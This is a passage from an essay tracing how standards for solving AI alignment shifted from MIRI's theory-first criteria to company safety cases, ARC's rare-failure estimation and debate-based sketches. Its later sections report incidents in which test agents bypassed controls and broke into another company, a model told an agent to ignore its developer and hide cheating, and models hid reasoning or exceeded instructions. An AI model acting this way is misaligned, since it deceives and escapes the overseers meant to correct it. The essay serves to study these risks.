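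The comparison with boilers helps the critics only if AI failures are survivable and informative, as boiler explosions were. For present models, they mostly have been. But MIRI has always argued that a superintelligence's failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The history of the method therefore cannot show that the criterion is unnecessary. Whether it is depends on how far the lessons of weak systems apply to strong ones, which Christiano and Soares disagreed about.

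### Where the exchanges broke off

Some of these arguments ended because one side conceded. MIRI agreed that a proof would not guarantee safety, and Barnett agreed that an AI may understand values without holding them. More often, people stopped replying. In 2017 Soares told readers of Dewey's post that their two organizations were still discussing its points, and hoped to publish some of the conversation. When a reader asked which foreseeable failures MIRI's theory would address, the reply was that it should help in a general way with many of them, including deception and unstable goals. The thread ends with a promise to think further and respond properly.

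Yudkowsky published detailed objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate but was unsure how hard Yudkowsky expected them to be. By then Christiano and others were working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo says they had immediately separated this work from the theoretical merits of the proposals that were supposed to justify it. The technique produced models that people liked to use, and OpenAI could sell them without knowing whether many safe imitators would stay safe when combined. In Ngo's account, people then took the accuracy of Christiano's forecasts as support for OpenAI's whole direction, and Christiano did nothing in public to correct them. If he is right, people lost interest in whether the approach would be safe before anyone had found out. His account is one participant's interpretation, written in hindsight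 with some anger, partly at himself.

The choice of judges may have mattered too. A commenter on Dewey's post noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors on MIRI had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted anyone as inclined to be critical, and two of the four advisors worked at OpenAI. Another participant, speaking only personally, replied that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and moved away from it. That reply answers the suspicion that the advisors did not understand the theory, but it does not explain why the OpenAI grant received less hostile scrutiny.

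MIRI contributed to the silence. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a sympathetic outsider who had spent some time studying MIRI's arguments regrets that it does not put more effort into talking to other alignment researchers. Its defenders have also left questions unanswered. In August 2026 a reader asked Ngo why the kind of conceptual progress he praises would not speed up dangerous AI, as other alignment research had. He replied that he had some intuitions, but that it was a deep gap and he would have to find a way to bridge it.

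## Timing, surviving theory groups and rival causes

Many of these arguments stopped before either side won, so something other than argument may have decided which criteria the field adopted. If the loss of jobs and funding decided it, the losses should have come before the criteria changed, theory groups that kept their funding should have kept stricter criteria in use among developers, and no other cause should explain the changes equally well.

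### Which came first

The first clear move toward measured results was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, when MIRI and FHI were both growing. The paper, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two colleagues, was about preventing accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior by badly designed machine learning systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, cover up a mess because its reward depended on seeing no mess, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean.

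Amodei and his co-authors suggested experiments for each kind of accident. In one, a simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of fragile obstacles, and researchers check whether it learns to avoid breaking things that its instructions never mention. Success in such an experiment can be measured. The paper did not claim that success would make a superintelligence safe, but it argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Its first four authors were also Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors on MIRI that year. They published their alternative to agent foundations while MIRI was still hiring, so they cannot have been filling a gap that MIRI left.

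In November 2016 Christiano argued for working on the alignment of "prosaic" AGI. He said that it might arrive before anyone had a theory of intelligence, and that researchers could start at once because the methods for building it already existed. If they found that nobody could align such a system, that would help persuade people not to build it. His proposal changed the kind of system a solution had to work for without lowering the standard for the solution.

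Yudkowsky came to accept a worse solution to alignment in at least one respect. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022), he wrote that he was not asking for provable alignment or for an AI with exactly the right values. He would accept an AGI that could perform one task large enough to end the danger from other AI projects, if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He no longer cared what method produced it, but he still wanted "justifiable cause to believe" that it would not kill everyone.

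A criterion for solving alignment sets both how much harm is tolerable and what grounds people need for expecting harm to stay within that limit. Yudkowsky raised the limit enormously but still demanded good grounds. He made this concession because he thought the field was failing. He was still at MIRI then, and it was two years before MIRI closed its agent foundations team.

Later changes came from the companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the protocols that AI developers began to publish in September 2023. These protocols describe what a company will do when its models reach a certain level of dangerous ability, and include conditions for halting development if the safeguards are insufficient. A year later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that they do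 not pose unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels".

| Date | Change in what people asked of a solution | Theory-first groups at the time |
|---|---|---|
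| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems" proposes experiments on accidents | MIRI and FHI growing |
| November 2016 | Christiano argues for aligning systems built with existing methods | MIRI has its first large grant from Open Philanthropy |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues define alignment as behavior that matches the user's intentions | MIRI makes its research private; FHI near its peak |
| 2020–2021 | No comparable change | Oxford freezes FHI's hiring; MIRI's second program fails |
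| June 2022 | Yudkowsky accepts a large risk of mass death | MIRI still employs its agent foundations team |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds; 16 of them commit to such policies in May 2024 | MIRI puts policy first; FHI closes |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | Safety cases and company frameworks ask for acceptable risk | MIRI's team has gone |

The changes of 2016 came before every loss in the table, so the losses cannot have caused them. The 2018 definition appeared in the same month as Soares's announcement of private research, too soon for his decision to have affected it. But these were statements by a few researchers, and most people now in the field arrived later. The losses could have affected which of the available standards these newcomers learned.

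The decline of the theory groups could more plausibly have affected the company policies, which came about five years after MIRI withdrew into private research and three years after FHI's hiring freeze. But the later criteria were not all softer. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a model that might be able to underperform deliberately on tests and undermine monitoring. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), written with researchers from the UK's AI safety institute, METR and elsewhere, concerns systems that hide their abilities and aims. A developer who follows either document cannot treat good behavior in tests as sufficient evidence of safety. Company safety work was therefore addressing the old worry about a treacherous turn within months of the two closures.

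### What the Alignment Research Center asks for

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. Its first large report, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, judged ideas by a two-person game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI to report what it knows, and a breaker describes a plausible situation in which the method would fail. The builder has to try again if the breaker's story is consistent, even if it is unlikely. A solution therefore has to work in the worst case anyone can think of.

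ARC now works on estimating how often a trained network would do something disastrous, including disasters too rare to appear in any test. It wants to calculate the rate from the network's structure. Suppose a disaster requires three internal conditions, each of which occurs on one input in a thousand. Researchers can measure each of these rates with a few hundred thousand trials. If the conditions are independent, the disaster occurs on

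> 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one input in a billion. A million tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it, but over a trillion uses it would happen about a thousand times. If the first two conditions always occur together, the rate is one in a million, and a trillion uses would produce about a million disasters. An estimate therefore has to start by presuming independence and then correct for every connection that matters.

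Can researchers expect to find the connections? Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian summary of a November 2026 *New York Times* report, illustrates ARC's basic idea with a coin. If the coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason.

In "A computational no-coincidence principle" (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman turned the idea into a mathematical conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits that turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, and what they do to the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should, or about 1,000 when n = 10. If none do, luck is not a believable explanation. Neyman conjectured that there is a fast checking procedure that accepts some reasonably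 short explanation for each circuit with no such outputs, and rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever explanation is offered. If he is right, a striking regularity always has a reason that somebody could check, though the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find it.

An early experiment showed that the method still needed much work. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare words, with true rates between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true rates by running each model about four billion times, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the word, and corrected for having searched, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. This was a mixed result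 for ARC, because a search can fail when the dangerous input is too hard to find, for example if an AI misbehaves only when it sees something nobody can forge.

If ARC's approach works, it would meet much of the old criterion. It would give people a reason to trust a system they had never seen fail, and developers could train the system to reduce the estimated risk. Developers would still have to define a disaster precisely enough for a calculation and specify the inputs the system will receive. The estimate would be a number, which a person could know without understanding, in any ordinary sense, how the system works.

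In late 2026 ARC had eight employees. One of them, according to Antena 3, was Mike Winer, a 30-year-old who gave up a promising career in physics to join in 2024. He had spent months testing his idea on simplified networks much smaller than real models, and had a conjecture that he could not prove. He asked ChatGPT for help, and in 77 seconds it produced two pages of research-level mathematics stating the conjecture. It rated the statement as plausibly true, but its first attempt at a proof was incomplete. Winer put the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50 percent, the chance that most people die as a result at 22 percent, and the chance that ARC helps to prevent this at 1 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a person can work full time toward a demanding criterion without expecting to meet it in time.

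### Four other attempts at a guarantee

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wants to build a Scientist AI, which explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. This resembles the tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, but Bengio also answers the objection that people will build agents anyway. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio's criterion is that these estimates should be honest and become more reliable with more computing power. He fears that with present training methods, more computing power makes deception more likely.

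The Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, for which Dalrymple developed his proposal to combine scientific models with proofs, has a budget of £59 million. A developer must supply a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI will act, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a proof that the AI's actions satisfy the specification with high enough probability. For an electricity grid, the proof might show that the chance of a blackout is below a set limit. The program comes closer than any other surviving one to the popular picture of what MIRI wanted. The objection MIRI raised in 2013 also applies to it, because the proof covers a model of the grid and the real grid may differ.

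The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. It funds experiments as well as theory, with strands in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. The institute's own alignment researchers have also tried to show how a theorem could enter a safety case. In "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving consider an AI that might sabotage the research it does for its developer. The developer trains it through debate against a copy of itself. The safety case then needs four claims:

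- The AI has become good at the debate game.
- An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest after deployment.
- The work can tolerate some errors.

Mathematics can help support the second claim by showing that honest arguments win under stated conditions. Developers would have to support the first claim with experiments and keep training the system to maintain the third. The sketch therefore requires more than good test results, but it allows occasional dishonesty if no single lie can do great harm.

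Irving was the institute's chief scientist and has since left. He put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the closest to agent foundations, and MIRI used to support it. Kosoy wants theorems about "regret", the difference between what an agent achieves and what it could have achieved had it known its environment from the start. In many simple settings, total regret after T steps grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. These theorems fail if some mistakes are permanent. If an agent must choose between two doors and cannot tell which one will destroy it, no strategy does well in both possible cases. In a 2019 paper, Kosoy let the agent hand some decisions to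 a human advisor who knows how to avoid such traps, and proved a bound on the agent's regret under that assumption. The approach is attractive because the theorem specifies exactly what the advisor must be able to do, but nobody has a comparable theorem for a modern language model. Kosoy pursues the agenda at CORAL, the two-person laboratory in the 2025 headcount.

### Whether developers borrow their standards

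ARIA's budget alone is roughly five times the total of Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI. If the loss of posts and money explains why developers' standards fell, this much new support for demanding criteria should have raised them again. There is little sign that it did before the incidents of 2026. Part of the reason may be that the new groups are young, or that a government agency can fund researchers but has no say in a company's decision to release a model.

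ARC does have such a connection through Christiano, who leads ARC and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That committee governs safety practices across OpenAI. Wiblin describes ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. A company does not have to wait for a backup plan, and OpenAI's published criteria do not require an estimate like the ones ARC is trying to produce.

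ARC, one of the leading theory groups, had its most visible effect on company standards through its experimental work. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy linking a company's safeguards to measured capabilities. Shortly afterward, ARC's evaluations team promoted this approach and helped to establish it, though many theorists consider it too weak. The team became METR, an independent organization, the same year.

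In November 2026 OpenAI chose its first outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four test or inspect existing models. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo was to have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

### Deep learning, timelines and laboratories

If the success of deep learning changed the criteria, the change should have started among people who worked closely with neural networks and reached theorists who kept their jobs. Both happened. "Concrete Problems" was written mostly by machine learning researchers, and ARC's mathematics is about trained networks instead of idealized reasoners. Deep learning also explains why the remaining demand for understanding shifted from designing agents to inspecting existing ones. It doesn't explain why anyone would stop wanting an explanation, since one seems more necessary when nobody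 designed the network.

Shorter timelines give people a reason to choose work that might pay off sooner, and perhaps to accept a greater risk of failure, but no new reason to consider a test more informative. Yudkowsky's 2022 statement fits this well, as does Open Philanthropy's 2025 request, which favored experiments without claiming that they would be enough for superintelligence. Shorter timelines therefore explain much of the change in what people work on, and the greater harm that some of them would tolerate, but do little to explain why a developer believes its present evidence is adequate.

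The entry of the laboratories explains that better. A company partway through training a model has to decide whether to continue, and a criterion for superintelligence does not help it decide. It needs a standard that some models pass, and it is likely to prefer one that lets it keep up with its rivals, particularly if it writes the standard and judges the results itself. OpenAI acknowledges this competitive pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the company's argument that common standards would let developers continue without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. If this explanation is right, company criteria will be framed in terms of acceptable risk, will depend on the model at hand, and will change when a new model makes the old rules inconvenient. The policies published since 2023 have the first two features,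 and OpenAI's 2026 revisions show the third, although they mostly added requirements.

The three causes that changed the criteria also contributed to MIRI's decline. Progress in deep learning and shorter timelines influenced both its change of direction in 2017 and the closure of its team. The laboratories offered safety researchers large models to work on, which MIRI could not match. To that extent, MIRI's decline was a symptom of these developments, and keeping the team open would not have removed them.

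MIRI's decline could also have been an intermediate step in the change of criteria. Once it stopped publishing and teaching, newcomers may have had nobody to explain the stricter standard to them. If so, ten years of donor-funded public teaching on agent foundations would have led more of them to adopt the old criteria. If the decline was only a symptom, the field's criteria would have changed just as much despite the teaching. Nobody tested this, and LawZero and ARIA are poor evidence either way because they started after the change and have their own criteria.

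The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the exception, because its dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little to do with AI progress. But FHI had no single criterion for solving alignment.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Safety cases usually come later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI wanted the argument before the system was finished because its agents had caused trouble outside the company during training and testing.

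Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and watch for signs that it knows when it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them, and use partly trained models to attack their own containment systems. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a training run, and training should stop automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

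These requirements are stricter than those OpenAI had in April 2025, when its framework listed a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a research topic, outside the three categories that carried firm obligations. By August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment".

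The criterion is still much weaker than the one Soares and Fallenstein set in 2014. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. MIRI would have taken that as a reason not to build the next level, whereas OpenAI treats it as a limit on how good a safety case can be. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. The commentator also wanted any attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it.

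The outside assessments show what kind of evidence the company has in mind. Apollo was to examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first comes closest to explaining why a model behaves well. The second and third depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose the assessors initially see a 20 percent chance that a model has a subversive aim, and tests would expose such an aim 90 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2 percent. If the model can hide its reasoning well enough that tests would expose the aim only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15 percent. Both figures apply to the model tested,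 and a more capable successor would need new ones.

Some funders had asked for more than this. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy warned against relying too heavily on one model to monitor another, and it starred research on training methods that would keep a model from ever trying to break its rules. It expected experiments to produce such methods, but the aim is close to what *Corrigibility* called for, an agent that never has a motive to deceive.

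### Pressure from the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed its internal controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several similar disclosures followed. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six reports that OpenAI released in September, including one about an unreleased model that wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and conceal its cheating. When it released the reports, OpenAI warned that the industry had not solved key problems in alignment.

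The incidents produced new demands almost at once. In *AI #178*, thezvi argued that better containment would not be enough, because the models had intended to do things they knew people did not want. thezvi wanted developers to restart training with a new approach if necessary, and to go no further until they had fixed the problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and called for laboratories to run like nuclear power plants. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he also wanted "new science" for controlling systems that act by themselves. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano said models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes was reliable yet. He thought developers might have to slow down or stop.

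In September, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

It says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment during research and asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for a given model. A model can therefore meet the standard without anyone knowing its goals, as long as the sandbox and the monitors work. That may be sensible for today's models, but a person who holds the old criterion would point out that a system much smarter than the people containing it makes all of those protections less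 reliable at the same time. OpenAI had also resumed releasing models by December, when thezvi, in *AI #197*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest one.

The demand that changed most in kind is that people be able to follow a model's reasoning. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published a letter asking it to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said the dismissals concerned sensitive information and were not a response to safety concerns. The company also agreed with the letter that the whole industry needed to make this commitment. Readable reasoning is much less than a theory of how a model works, since the written steps may not be the ones the model actually used. But requiring it sets a standard for what people can understand,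 and a model could fail that standard even if it behaved perfectly.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further a few weeks later. InfoCom reports their view that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety and alignment techniques increased, but companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. This has the same general form as MIRI's condition for lifting a halt, but OpenAI would keep building up to each limit, while MIRI would stop first. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. They would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published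 for its own models.

The theory-first groups had not recovered when these demands appeared. OpenAI tightened its rules after its own agents attacked another company. The people asking for more included insiders who held posts, such as Christiano, and outside commentators. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Shapira (2026) restated the old criterion almost in full, writing that people must know what a superintelligence that does what they want would look like before they build one that doesn't. He dismissed the companies' tests of their models' behavior as psychoanalysis.
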